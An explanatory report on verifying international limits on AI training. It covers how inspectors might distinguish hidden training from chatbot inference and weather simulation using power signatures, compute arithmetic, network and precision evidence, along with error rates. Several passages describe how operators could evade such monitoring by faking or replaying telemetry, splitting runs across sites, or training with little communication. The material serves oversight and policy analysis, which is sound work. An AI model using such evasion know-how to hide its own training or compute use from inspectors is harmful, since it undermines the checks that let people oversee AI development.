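# Telling hidden AI training apart from declared commercial and scientific computing

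## What inspectors must tell apart, and how the computations work

Several proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) would forbid training very capable AI models but leave most other large-scale computing unrestricted. To check such a rule, inspectors must find out what a large computer is doing, and the same computer can often do permitted and forbidden work equally well. For example, a hall might contain 10,000 accelerators, which are processors for large parallel calculations (usually graphics processors, or GPUs) that run both AI and much of scientific simulation. The hall's operator, the company or state that controls it, declares that 7,000 of them answer chatbot users' questions and the other 3,000 forecast the weather. An inspector who does not trust the operator must determine whether the hall is also training a frontier model, meaning one near the limit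 of what AI can currently do.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats finding secret data centers and accounting for the use of known ones as separate tasks. This inspector already knows where the hall is, so only the second task applies.

### Why anyone would need to know

The idea of enforcing limits on AI training by monitoring hardware goes back largely to Shavit (2023), *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla was a DeepMind language model). Rival companies or governments might all prefer to test their models more carefully, or to give up a dangerous kind of model, but each has a reason to continue because it can't see whether the others are holding back. Shavit compares this with the early nuclear age. The same centrifuges can produce uranium for power stations or, if run for longer and in another configuration, for bombs.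 The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects facilities so that states can use nuclear power despite this risk. Shavit assumes that the inspected party will cheat only if it can still appear compliant. Inspectors can therefore expect the hall's operator to admit them and give them a declaration, but the declaration may be false.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examine how to show that known computers are not carrying out a large training run. They acknowledge that the size of a run is only a rough stand-in for its danger, and that better algorithms will let smaller runs produce dangerous models. They also assume that the likely cheat is a state with plenty of money and skill, a much harder opponent than a careless company.

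The most detailed draft agreement so far comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, single additions or multiplications) and put runs above 10²² under supervision. Disputes over those thresholds, or over what counts as training, are about the rule itself. Non-AI work and running existing models would stay legal, but monitoring would cover any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 NVIDIA H100 accelerators. The draft's examples include "every supercomputer", so a weather center would also have to satisfy inspectors. If inspectors could not get enough assurance about some AI hardware, its owner would have to switch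 it off. An inspector who cannot tell forbidden training from permitted work may therefore allow a forbidden model to be trained or stop a permitted service.

### Training

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in layers. Training changes these numbers until the model predicts text well. The text is split into tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) follows the process through the hardware.

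In the forward pass, an accelerator takes a batch of text and multiplies it by the weights of each layer in turn to predict the next token at every position. The software compares these predictions with the real text and computes an error. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse and computes a gradient for every weight, which measures how the error would change if that weight changed slightly. This takes about twice the arithmetic of the forward pass, because each layer needs one set of gradients for its own weights and another to pass back to the layer before it. An accelerator can hold only a slice of the text in memory at a time, so it usually repeats both passes on several slices and adds up the gradients before updating the weights.

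The next step is synchronization. In the simplest arrangement, each accelerator holds a full copy of the model and has processed different text, so each has a different gradient. The accelerators must combine these gradients before continuing, or their copies of the model would diverge. In the last step, the optimizer update, each accelerator uses the combined gradient to change its weights. The cycle then repeats with new text.

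Avesani and colleagues give the small example of a model with 128 million parameters trained on eight GPUs. Each GPU processes two slices of 32,768 tokens, for a total of 524,288. The GPUs then exchange gradients once, each about 256 megabytes at two bytes per parameter, and update their weights. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the gradient would be 200 gigabytes. Models of that size do not fit on one accelerator, so operators also divide the model among machines, which adds traffic within each step. The machines must still combine their gradients before each update.

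This cycle shows up in power draw, because accelerators use more power while they compute than while they wait for data from one another. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, put the iteration cadence, the rate at which the cycle repeats, at about once a second. Every step waits for the slowest accelerator, so the power draw of thousands of accelerators rises and falls together. On a single GPU, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the optimizer update distinguishes training most clearly. Power drops during this phase, and they expect this is because memory speed limits it, leaving the arithmetic units partly idle.

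### Inference

Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs. The weights do not change, so inference needs only forward passes, without backward passes, gradients to combine or optimizer updates.

A language model answers a user in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens at once in a single forward pass. Prefill is short, keeps the arithmetic units busy and draws more power than the second phase, decode, in which the model generates its answer. Decode takes a separate forward pass for each new token, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains. These passes have to run one after another because each token becomes part of the input for the next. Each pass also has to fetch the weights from memory again, which would be wasteful for a single conversation. Serving software therefore processes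 many conversations together, letting new ones join and finished ones leave at every step.

A chatbot service runs irregularly because the length of a step changes with the mix of conversations, and prompts arrive whenever users type them. Kimpson and colleagues therefore model its power use as fluctuations spread over a wide range of frequencies, with no steady rhythm. They based this model on how serving software schedules its work and had no recordings from a real data center to check it against. The contrast with training is less clear when the training is reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying out answers and receiving scores for them. Such a run spends part of its time generating tokens, just as a chatbot does, before it updates its weights.

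When a large model is split across several accelerators, they also exchange data during inference, so network traffic between accelerators does not prove training. But a chatbot service has no reason to regularly exchange gradients that are together as large as the model.

### Simulation

A weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid of cells and stores a few quantities for each cell, such as temperature, pressure, humidity and wind. The computer uses the equations of physics to calculate values for the whole grid a short time later from the current ones, stores the new values, and repeats. The model contains no text and, in its traditional form, does not learn.

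If the grid has a spacing of 10 kilometers, about 5 million columns of air cover the Earth's surface. With 100 levels per column, the model has about 500 million cells. A ten-day forecast with a time step of one minute takes 14,400 steps. A finer grid has more cells and also needs shorter steps to keep the calculation stable. Dividing the columns among the hall's 3,000 weather accelerators gives each one a block of roughly 40 by 40 columns.

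A cell's next state depends on the cells around it. An accelerator already holds the data for cells in the middle of its block, but cells at the edge also depend on values from adjacent blocks, so neighboring accelerators swap boundary data at every step. A block of 40 by 40 columns has 156 columns along its edge. At 100 levels, ten quantities per cell and eight bytes per number, the boundary data comes to about 1.2 megabytes. Real codes often send a border several cells deep, which makes the total a few times larger but still far smaller than the 256 megabytes that even the small language model above had to synchronize. The boundary data also goes mostly to a handful of neighbors, whereas a gradient has to reach every copy of the model.

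Numerical precision is a second difference. Many simulations use 64-bit arithmetic (double precision, or FP64), which stores each number in eight bytes, because rounding errors build up over thousands of steps. AI training hardly uses FP64, since 16 bits or fewer are enough. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues lists limits on numerical precision as a possible way to separate AI from other work. Precision is less useful for distinguishing weather forecasting from AI training than it is for some other sciences, because some forecasting codes now run largely in 32 bits.

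In its timing, simulation resembles training more closely than chatbot serving does, because all its processors repeatedly compute and exchange data in step. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their power meter detects a regular schedule rather than training itself, and that other work with a similar cycle can set it off. The operator's two declared workloads therefore complicate inspection for different reasons. The chatbot uses the same kind of model and the same forward pass as training but lacks the regular cycle, while the weather forecast may well have that cycle but uses different arithmetic.

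### How much computation each takes

Two rules of thumb cover most language models. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) gives the derivation. In a forward pass each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2 × N operations per token. The backward pass costs twice that, another 4 × N. Hence:

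- training on T tokens takes about 6 × N × T operations;
- inference takes about 2 × N operations for each token that the model reads or writes.

Both rules leave out some arithmetic that grows with the length of the text. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N should include only those parameters.

Suppose the hall secretly trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. That takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations, six times the limit in the draft agreement. The draft rates an H100 at 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If training achieves a plausible 40% of that, 10,000 H100s perform about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and finish in 17 or 18 days. With 10 million tokens per optimizer update, each update takes about one and a half seconds, which fits the cadence Kimpson and colleagues describe. An operator who diverted only 1,000 H100s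 would need almost six months for the whole run, but would cross the 10²⁴ limit after about a month.

When a model of the same size answers a 1,500-token prompt with 500 tokens, the exchange takes 2,000 × 2 × 10¹¹ = 4 × 10¹⁴ operations, less than half a second of one H100 at full speed. The training run takes as many operations as 15 billion such exchanges, but a chatbot handling 100 million exchanges a day reaches that total in 150 days. A large number of operations is therefore not in itself evidence of training.

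The inspector could instead add up the declared work and look for a remainder. Scher and Thiergart describe this approach, in which the operator shows that too few unexplained chip-hours are left for a violation. This is difficult in the hall because a hundred million exchanges a day account for only about 7% of what the 7,000 chatbot accelerators could do at full speed. Much of the rest may be capacity that legitimately goes unused, since generating tokens one at a time uses the arithmetic units poorly and demand falls at night. But some of it could be training, and the sum alone is not enough to distinguish the two.

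### Who might be hiding the training

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) distinguish two kinds of evader. One is a cloud customer who rents accelerators and trains a model on them while pretending to do something else. The customer controls the programs that run on the rented machines, while the cloud company controls the hardware, the host's operating system, and the software that divides the machines among customers. If the company is honest, it can monitor the machines itself and report to the inspector. It can monitor only its own data centers, though, and a customer might spread one run over several clouds to keep each part below a reporting threshold.

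The other evader is the operator of the whole machine, who controls all the software, decides which job runs where and when, and has physical access to the hardware. Accelerators report their own power, temperature and memory use (telemetry), but software under the operator's control passes these readings on. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that such an operator could invent the readings or replay old ones from an authorized job. Rahman and Tajdari agree that, against an operator, their method needs hardware that prevents anyone from switching off, altering or faking the readings. Sensors that belong to the inspector avoid this weakness but require physical access to the building.

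Whether the operator or a customer is hiding the training, it still requires the backward pass, which takes about twice the arithmetic of the forward pass and uses energy. Rahman and Tajdari therefore expect disguises designed for one setting to work reasonably well in the other, and they think a detection method that holds up against one evader provides some evidence about how it would perform against the other. In the hall, the inspector has to plan for deception by the operator, who signed the declaration, but a customer may be deceiving the operator at the same time.

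### Detection rate and false-alarm rate

A method for spotting training can fail by missing it or by raising an alarm over permitted work. The detection rate is the share of forbidden training that the method flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of permitted work that it wrongly flags. (Many papers call these the true-positive rate, or recall, and the false-positive rate.)

Suppose the inspector records the hall's power use for a week and splits the recording into 2,000 observations of about five minutes each. The hall ran undeclared training during 100 of them and only declared work during the other 1,900. The method flags 96 of the 100, a detection rate of 96%, and 19 of the 1,900, a false-alarm rate of 1%. Kimpson and colleagues report a detection rate of at least 96% at that false-alarm rate, using simulated power data and assuming the operator does not try to hide the training.

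In a week without any training, the same method would still raise about 20 false alarms, nearly three a day. Accuracy, the share of all observations that a method labels correctly, doesn't show how many false alarms the method raises or how much training it misses. A method that never raised an alarm would be 95% accurate in the first week, despite missing all the training, and 100% accurate in the second.

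Error rates also depend on whether one counts single observations or whole training runs. A run lasts for weeks and produces thousands of observations, so a method that flags only a third of them may still catch almost every run, provided that its misses are not concentrated in the same runs. False alarms also add up over time and across machines. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, monitored one GPU with a rule that raises an alarm when three out of five windows are suspicious, and had one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One event is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but if this rate held for each of the hall's 10,000 accelerators, the inspector would face more than 1,100 false alarms an hour.

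Most methods produce a score, and the inspector chooses the threshold above which it raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more training but also flags more innocent work. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to accept the extra false alarms, and a cloud company to set the threshold higher because false alarms could drive away paying customers.

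## Defining which computation is forbidden

An inspector can test only for what the agreement forbids, so its wording determines which measurements are useful and how strong the evidence must be. Suppose the hall's weather office spends two hours training a small neural network to forecast storms. Under a ban on all training, this job breaks the agreement. Under the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ operations, it is legal and may be too small to need reporting. If the agreement permits only listed jobs, it is legal only if it is on the list. The accelerators do the same work and draw the same power in all three cases.

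### What each rule requires an inspector to prove

A ban on all training is the easiest rule to write down. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes the corresponding check, which aims to establish that monitored computers run only inference from permitted models. Even a single optimizer update is a breach, so the inspector doesn't have to measure how much training took place. Training is therefore easy to judge once found, but its absence is very hard to prove. For example, training a model with 100 billion parameters on another billion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁰ operations, which the hall's 10,000 accelerators could finish in two and a half minutes.

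Because a threshold allows some training, an inspector who finds training must also work out how large the run is and which other jobs belong to it. The draft by Scher and colleagues prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and further training above 10²³ for models that existed before the agreement. Runs above 10²² are supervised. Before one starts, the developer must report the training code, the data and the expected number of operations, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing. These runs may use only approved techniques, so the inspectors have to read the code as well as count operations.

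The right threshold also changes over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, a run at the limit would produce a model that once took 27 times as much computation.

A rule that permits only listed jobs makes the operator responsible for showing what the machine is doing. *notes on software based compute usage verification* asks whether owners could prove cryptographically that they are "not doing very much besides a particular allowed computation". The inspector then doesn't need to know what training looks like, which helps if training methods change. But the inspector does need a way to recognize each listed job, such as a recorded signature or replay, and a tight limit on whatever remains. If the operator accounts convincingly for 90% of the hall, the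 other 10% is still 1,000 accelerators, enough to cross the 10²⁴ limit in about a month. The rule also delays honest users, since every new forecasting code or chatbot model has to wait for someone to add it to the list.

Some proposals would restrict the purpose of computation or the quality of the resulting model. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want AI companies to move computation away from work that makes models more capable, though they admit that this category is hard to define precisely. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help, but less than other measures, partly because developers could game the number. To check compliance with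 either kind of restriction, an inspector would need the operator's research plans or the model itself, because a power meter can't measure purpose or quality. Scher and colleagues would also rather limit what a model can do, but they count operations instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

### Reinforcement learning and generated data

In a reinforcement learning run, a model generates answers and then trains on them. If it trains once on everything it generates, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations under the 2 × N and 6 × N rules, but a much larger share of machine time. If the accelerators reach 5% of their peak speed while generating and 40% while training, they spend 73% of their time generating. An inspector who checked at random moments would then mostly see activity very similar to a chatbot service.

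The draft's definition of a training run includes reinforcement learning but leaves unclear whether text generation counts toward the total. Under the 10²³ limit, a model with 100 billion parameters could learn from about 167 billion tokens if only the learning counts, or 125 billion if generation counts too. The gap widens when a run discards most of the answers it generates. If it learns from only one answer in four, generation takes more operations than learning.

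Public figures give only a rough idea of how much of frontier training is reinforcement learning. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, took 3 × 10²⁴ operations. They estimate about 4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-R1, which the same company made by applying reinforcement learning to V3's base model. The difference suggests that reinforcement learning made up a quarter of R1's total, but because both figures are rounded, the true share could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than 40%. The American company xAI said in July 2025 that it had run reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model at the scale of pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text. That would make reinforcement learning about half of Grok 4's training.

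Text generated by one model can also be used to train another. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* mentions suggestions that OpenAI trained o3 using many runs of an earlier model, o1. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that the consequences of growing inference depend on whether it serves outside users or is used for training inside the company.

These two uses could be the same computation in the data hall. A chatbot that writes 500 tokens in each of 100 million exchanges a day produces 50 billion tokens a day. After 200 days it has written 10 trillion, as many as the hidden training run in the earlier example needs. Writing them takes 2 × 10²⁴ operations, twice the draft's limit for training, but doesn't change the model's weights. The draft restricts data generation as a method of building frontier models, but it counts only a process that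 optimizes a model's parameters as a training run.

Dean and Larsen count deliberate data generation as capabilities work. They have a separate category for customer conversations that a company later trains on, directly or after paraphrasing them. A conversation can therefore move into that category weeks after the accelerators processed it. To detect this, an inspector would have to trace the text using the operator's records or checks on what leaves the building.

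### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a small, specialized set of examples. Some versions freeze the original weights and train a small add-on, perhaps 1% as large. The error must still pass back through the layers, but the accelerators no longer compute gradients for the frozen weights, so the arithmetic falls from about 6 operations per parameter for each token to about 4. The gradients that the accelerators exchange shrink much more, from 200 gigabytes per update to 2 gigabytes for a model with 100 billion parameters. This kind of fine-tuning therefore leaves much less network traffic for an inspector to notice, though most of the arithmetic remains.

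Scher and colleagues set their lower limit at 10²³ operations to prevent large changes to existing models. By their count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations each by mid-2025. Developers had publicly released the weights of many of these models, and no agreement can recall them.

Small changes to a model can matter too. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) cites earlier work showing that safety training can be easy and cheap to remove from a model with public weights. A compute threshold high enough to spare hobbyists will not stop this. A ban on all training would cover it, but inspectors would then have to find jobs that last minutes.

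### Weather models that learn

Many newer weather models are neural networks that learn from decades of past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere. They have the same training cycle as a language model, so an inspector who proves that the hall's weather accelerators are training something may have found only legitimate weather research.

The amount of computation distinguishes frontier AI training from the training of scientific models much better than the method does. GraphCast, a weather model that Google DeepMind published in 2023, took about four weeks to train on 32 of Google's TPU v4 accelerators. At a peak speed of 275 trillion operations a second each, that is at most 2.1 × 10²² operations. DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the frontier in August 2025, took at least 140 times as many.

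Training runs well below the hardware's peak speed. At 40% of peak, GraphCast's training would have used about 8.5 × 10²¹ operations, slightly below the level at which the draft requires approval. The hall's 3,000 weather accelerators could perform that many operations in two hours. They would need about ten days to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a declared weather model that kept all of them training for a month would call for an explanation.

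Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of AI may be too broad. Their draft allows exemptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other uses that the agreement's technical body considers safe. An exempt run may exceed 10²⁴ operations under supervision. A weather office could presumably apply for an exemption, but an inspector would then have to confirm that the run really was training a weather model, and could not do so from the number of operations alone.

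### Why a threshold needs totals from many sites

The hidden run in the earlier example takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations. If its developer spread it evenly over seven data centers, each would do less than 10²⁴, and the inspector at each site could truthfully report that it had stayed under the limit.

Splitting a training run among several providers to keep each part below a compute limit is what Seferis and Fist call compute structuring, after the practice of splitting bank transfers to stay below reporting limits. The providers may work in sequence, each continuing from the last one's weights, or at the same time, exchanging updates. In either case, the relevant total is all the compute used to train the model. An inspector in one data hall can establish how much that hall contributed, but to find the total also needs to know where the starting weights came from and where the finished ones went.

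Seferis and Fist propose that cloud companies collect the information for these totals. Their method compares each job with three thresholds: total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the links between machines. A job above all three counts as training, and a job above only some of them counts as potential training. For a legal limit of 10²⁶ operations, they suggest examining jobs from 10²⁴ operations up, because smaller jobs can add up to a large one. The method then adds together a customer's suspicious jobs that run one after another, as well as simultaneous jobs that exchange a lot of data. If the total or the combined speed is too high, someone inspects the customer.

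The first step would probably flag both legitimate jobs in the hall, because the chatbot performs about 4 × 10²² operations a day and passes 10²⁴ after 25 days, and the weather simulation needs fast links. Seferis and Fist accept unnecessary inspections to avoid missing a dangerous run. They expect the number of inspections to be manageable because few companies can afford frontier training.

The case for this method rests on reasoning about possible evasions, not a trial on real workloads, so it gives no detection rate. It also assumes fewer than ten relevant cloud providers, all of which identify their customers and share reports on large jobs. Political agreement on that sharing is probably harder to get than the data, most of which the providers already collect. The method is also designed to catch dishonest customers of honest providers, but in the hall the suspect supplies the figures.

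Seferis and Fist identify one technical failure case, in which separate sites can train together while exchanging almost no data. The experiments they cite cut communication about 500-fold, but used only four sites with eight accelerators each and models of up to a billion parameters. They argue that even a thousandfold cut would leave visible traffic at frontier scale, averaging 200 megabytes per update for a model with 100 billion parameters. Another team has since trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, across 20 groups of machines that exchanged compressed updates only occasionally, so the small size of the earlier experiments is now less reassuring.

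Scher and Thiergart expect that a state breaking an agreement would spread its training widely, and suggest that inspectors may need to monitor even fairly small data centers. The draft's approval level of 10²² operations also makes spreading a hidden run harder, because the developer would need more than 600 parts instead of seven to keep each part below that level. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) warns that, whatever the limit, prohibited work can move to computers outside effective monitoring, and therefore wants companies to keep audited ledgers of all their computation.

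### The dispute over allowing inference only

Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, is the best-known proposal to begin with a complete ban. Under the plan, the United States and China lead an agreement to delay superintelligence. According to *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, countries declare their computers and the whole world temporarily pauses new training, probably with inference-only verification. Checks that allow limited training come later.

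One argument for this order is that it makes the inspector's job simpler, because nobody has to add up operations across sites or decide whether a training method is acceptable. Lui, who warns against relying on the approach, agrees that verifying limited training is arguably more demanding.

Supporters also compare inference-only checks with switching everything off. In the summary *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, expects that a training pause agreed today would probably mean shutting down data centers, because the technical tools are not ready. Tools that let chatbots keep running would make a treaty cheaper and therefore more likely. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* puts the plan's monitoring technology one to two years away.

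*Notes on software based compute usage verification* expresses more doubt that this requires new cryptography. Governments could instead put the accelerators in a data center in Greenland, where an American and a Chinese technician would jointly set up each one.

Some of the technology exists in early form. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a system in which a provider commits to a particular model and then proves cryptographically that each response came from it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on AI development. They would show that the hall's chatbot answers are genuine, but the inspector would still need to know what else the accelerators had been running.

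*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes physical obstacles to training, including wiping the accelerators' memory every few minutes and recomputing outputs to check for hidden data. The author thinks any one of these obstacles would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms, and guesses that developers would need at least a year to find a way around them, unless AI greatly speeds up the research.

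In December 2026, Lui warned against putting all or most of the technical and political effort into inference-only checks, though Lui thinks work on them should continue. Lui points out that verifying training would allow some of it to go on. This could matter to a government that wants a better storm model. If inspectors can confirm only that no training is happening, the government has to do without the model or weaken the ban. Plan A will also need tools for checking limited training when its pause ends, and they will not be ready if everyone has spent the pause working on something else.

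Leaving inference unrestricted may not be safe either. Much of the work of reinforcement learning is inference, and so is generating training data. Dean and Larsen also count inference as capabilities work when a company uses it internally to improve its models, for example by running a coding agent. An inspector could correctly certify that a data hall had trained nothing, even though its accelerators had been used for months to help design the next model. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for this to bring superintelligence much closer. Once models are capable enough, inspectors would have to check what the models are working on, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than checking whether anyone is training a new one.

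## Checking which machines could hide a training run

Before observing any job, an inspector can list the hall's hardware and work out the most training it could do. This removes the smallest clusters from suspicion. The draft agreement leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and at 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s would need five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. The hall's 10,000 H100s would need three days at the same efficiency, so a hardware list cannot rule out a hidden training run there. The list can still help the inspector judge whether the equipment fits the declared work and how much of the equipment the operator would have to divert to a hidden run.

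### What the equipment shows

An earlier American rule depended on equipment alone. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a 2023 executive order, revoked in January 2025, that made cloud companies report clusters with more than 10²⁰ operations a second and more than 100 gigabits a second of network bandwidth. Reaching that speed in 16-bit arithmetic takes about 100,000 H100s. The hall has a tenth as many and would have escaped the rule, although it could perform 10²⁶ operations in under ten months. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the same order required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A limit on speed also has to specify the precision of the arithmetic, because about 5,700 of NVIDIA's newest accelerators, called Rubin, would reach 10²⁰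 operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic.

Checking memory capacity rules out very few machines. A common way of training stores about 16 bytes per parameter, for the weight, its gradient and the optimizer's running averages. At that rate, a model with 100 billion parameters takes 1.6 terabytes, the memory of 20 H100s. Serving the same model takes 200 gigabytes. The state of the weather model described earlier takes only 40 gigabytes and would fit on one accelerator, but the weather office needs 3,000 accelerators for speed.

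Training also has to keep intermediate results in memory for the backward pass, but software can discard some of these and recompute them later. In *BaGuaLu-2*, Zhai, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.04 trillion parameters on accelerators with 64 gigabytes of memory each, less than an H100 has. In a smaller test on 512 accelerators, recomputing the results of every layer lowered training speed from 30.0% of peak to 24.6%. So a shortage of memory may slow training without preventing it.

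Links between accelerators matter more, and O'Gara and colleagues call fast links a key requirement for training the most advanced models. Inside a server, each NVIDIA H100 has 900 gigabytes per second of link bandwidth, and each newer Blackwell accelerator has 1,800. Training a large model uses these links heavily, while a weather simulation needs far less bandwidth.

AI clusters and scientific supercomputers can have the same network bandwidth between servers. Each eight-accelerator server in the cluster that Zhai and colleagues used has 1.6 terabits a second. *Extreme-Scale Linear-Scaling Kohn-Sham DFT at 100 Million Atoms* (2026), a paper about a physics simulation, reports the same figure for each node of LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer. An inspector could not tell from bandwidth per node which of the two machines trains language models.

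A thin network is somewhat better evidence that a machine was designed for simulation. *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025) reports that the network of China's newer Sunway supercomputer has 48 upward connections for every 256 downward ones. Having so few upward connections hampers training, where processors exchange gradients, more than simulation, where they exchange boundary data. But the operator could change the cables after the inspector leaves. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the links so that the hardware can help verify which accelerators are connected.

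Storage capacity is a poor guide to which machines could hide a training run. Ten trillion tokens of text take up about 45 terabytes. A ten-day weather forecast that saves the whole atmosphere once an hour writes almost 10 terabytes, so five such forecasts need more space than the training text.

Cooling doesn't separate the workloads either, because both can run on the same hot accelerators. Cooling capacity is more useful for checking whether the list is complete. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw up to 7 megawatts. If the hall's cooling could handle several times the load of the listed machines, the inspector should ask what else is in the building, though the operator may have planned to expand.

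### Double precision in recent accelerators

Number precision looks like the clearest difference between a science machine and an AI machine. FP64 keeps about 16 significant decimal digits, while the 16-bit formats used in training keep two or three. Designers have to divide a chip's area between circuits for each format, and AI customers have little use for FP64.

The table gives peak speeds per accelerator in trillions of operations a second. Manufacturers often advertise a doubled speed that applies only when half the numbers in a matrix are zero, so the table uses the ordinary speed. The Blackwell figures (B200 and B300) are NVIDIA's specifications for eight-accelerator servers, divided by eight. The FP64 figure for the H100 comes from *Nvidia and fp64?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, and the MI455X figures come from AMD.

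| Accelerator | FP64 | 16-bit | 8-bit | 16-bit speed divided by FP64 speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 67 | 990 | 2,000 | 15 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 37 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 61 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 1.25 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 1,800 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 33 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 121 |
| AMD MI455X | 5 | 5,000 | 20,100 | 1,000 |

The B300 is a revised B200 with about one thirtieth of the B200's FP64 speed. AMD made a similar cut between the MI355X and the MI455X, which followed in July 2026. Tom's Hardware's *AMD announces MI350X and MI355X AI GPUs* lists the MI355X at 78.6 trillion FP64 operations a second. That is about 16 times the MI455X's speed. NVIDIA's Rubin partly reverses the company's cut, so a newer accelerator isn't always worse at FP64.

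AMD now plans separate products for scientific computing and AI. It projects that its MI430X, due in 2027, will reach 288 trillion FP64 operations a second, 58 times the speed of the MI455X. But the MI430X has as much memory as the MI455X and is almost a quarter as fast in 4-bit arithmetic. Fast FP64 hardware is therefore no evidence that a machine cannot train AI.

If an operator declares that a hall full of B300s forecasts the weather, an inspector has good reasons not to dismiss the claim because of the hardware, even before considering emulation. One is that the B300 kept the B200's full 32-bit speed of 75 trillion operations a second, so a forecasting code that runs mainly in 32 bits would lose little from the FP64 cut.

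Many simulations also spend most of their time waiting for memory. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives the example of a grid calculation that updates each cell from its own value and those of six neighbors, performing about half an operation for every byte it fetches. The B300's memory delivers 8 terabytes a second, enough for 4 trillion operations, but its FP64 circuits can do only about 1.3 trillion, so the calculation runs at a third of the speed the memory would allow. An H100's memory delivers only 3.35 terabytes a second, which limits the same calculation to about 1.7 trillion operations. On this kind of work, a B300 is about three quarters as fast as an H100, though judging by the specifications it would be more than 50 times slower.

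### Emulating double precision

Software can also produce FP64 results on low-precision circuits, mainly through the Ozaki scheme. The first version of the scheme cuts each long number into short pieces, multiplies the pieces and adds up the products. The second version uses remainders.

17 can be multiplied by 23 using only the remainders each number leaves when divided by 7, 8 and 9. For 17 these are 3, 1 and 8, and for 23 they are 2, 7 and 5. Multiplying each pair takes only single-digit multiplication and gives 6, 7 and 40, and the 40 becomes 4 because that is its remainder when divided by 9. The only whole number below 504 (7 × 8 × 9) that leaves remainders of 6, 7 and 4 is 391, the correct product. The real scheme converts matrices of FP64 numbers into scaled integers and uses more divisors, so that low-precision circuits can do the multiplications and ordinary arithmetic can reassemble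 the answer.

Matsuoka, who directs the computational science center at RIKEN, the Japanese research institute, argues that 8-bit circuits could do most of the matrix arithmetic in scientific computing. His figures imply that emulating one FP64 operation takes about 37 operations at 8-bit precision. The B300 has enough 8-bit capacity that it would still perform about 135 trillion emulated operations a second, twice the H100's real FP64 speed. For Rubin, Matsuoka's model gives 473 trillion, whereas NVIDIA specifies 200 trillion for emulated matrix multiplication.

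Matsuoka's B300 figure comes from a model. *EmuGEMM* (Lu, Maeder and colleagues, 2026) measured emulation on real accelerators. For multiplying matrices of complex numbers, its software was up to 2.3 times as fast as NVIDIA's standard FP64 routine on the H100's generation and up to 5.5 times as fast on Blackwell. However, the software uses 8-bit integer circuits, which NVIDIA cut by about 96% between the B200 and the B300. The results imply a peak speed that matches the B200's, so they show that emulation works but don't confirm Matsuoka's estimate for the B300, where emulation matters most.

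Emulation works best on large matrix multiplications, but many simulations use few of these. With current conversion overhead, Matsuoka expects some calculations on sparse matrices, which are mostly zeros, to run better on the remaining FP64 circuits. An emulated three-dimensional Fourier transform, a common step in physics codes, would take five to seven times the minimum that the B300's memory speed allows, but would still be faster than on those circuits.

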